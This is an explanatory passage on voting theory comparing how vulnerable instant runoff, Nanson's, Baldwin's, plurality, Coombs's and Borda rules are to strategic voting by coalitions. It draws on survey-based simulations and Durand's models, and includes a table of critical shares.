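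Another way to compare rules is to count the elections in which some group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots. Goto and Nakada cite a 2006 finding by Favardin and Lepelley that, with three candidates, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules are less open to manipulation than rules that add up position scores in one round.

Green-Armytage and colleagues built 126,637 three-candidate elections from German surveys in which people rated politicians. A coalition could have changed the result by voting strategically in 2.0 per cent of them under instant runoff, 15.4 per cent under Nanson's rule and 15.6 per cent under Baldwin's. The figures were 22.5 per cent for plurality, 34.3 per cent for Coombs's rule without a stop and 37.7 per cent for the Borda count. These figures measure how often strategic voting could succeed, assuming that the coalition knows every ballot and nobody else responds.

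Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, attributes the low figure for instant runoff to a stronger kind of Condorcet winner. Suppose that more than 1/k of the voters rank C first among any k candidates that include C. A coalition trying to elect D instead consists of voters who prefer D to C, so while D remains, none of C's first-place votes come from the coalition and it cannot take any away. C therefore has more than the average number of first-place votes in each of these rounds and cannot be eliminated before D.

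A coalition has more power under Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, because voters who prefer D to C can bury C to deny it points. C is certain to be safe if, for every rival D, the voters who prefer C to D give C an above-average Borda score by themselves in every group of candidates that contains C and D. The honest 14-voter election above does not meet this condition, because the nine voters who prefer C to B give C only 12 points, below the average of 14.

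Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, compares rules in a model where a certain share of voters hold the same ranking and the rest choose one at random. As the electorate grows, the chance that a coalition can manipulate the result falls towards zero if this share is above a critical value, which depends on the rule, and rises towards one if it is below. With m candidates, the critical value for Baldwin's and Nanson's rules is (m − 2)/(4m − 5).

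| Critical share | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baldwin's and Nanson's rules | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Coombs's rule without a stop | 25.0% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| Borda count | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |

The model is deliberately crude, but it predicted the order of most rules well when Durand tested it on Netflix film ratings and political election ballots. Among elections with at least five candidates, the share open to manipulation differed by less than half a percentage point between Baldwin's and Nanson's rules in each dataset. Coombs's rule did worse than the model predicted.

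Instant runoff can be made Condorcet consistent without becoming easier to manipulate. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved this for any rule under which a majority that knows the other ballots can always elect whomever it likes. If no coalition can change the result under such a rule, then no majority prefers another candidate to the winner, W, so W is the Condorcet winner, apart from ties. The modified rule elects any Condorcet winner before the usual count begins. A coalition that wants D cannot make D the Condorcet winner, because the voters who prefer W to D are a majority and are outside the coalition. It could at most stop W from appearing as the Condorcet winner on the ballots and so force the usual count, which by assumption it cannot win. In the German survey elections, instant runoff was open to manipulation in 2.0 per cent of cases, both with and without this check.
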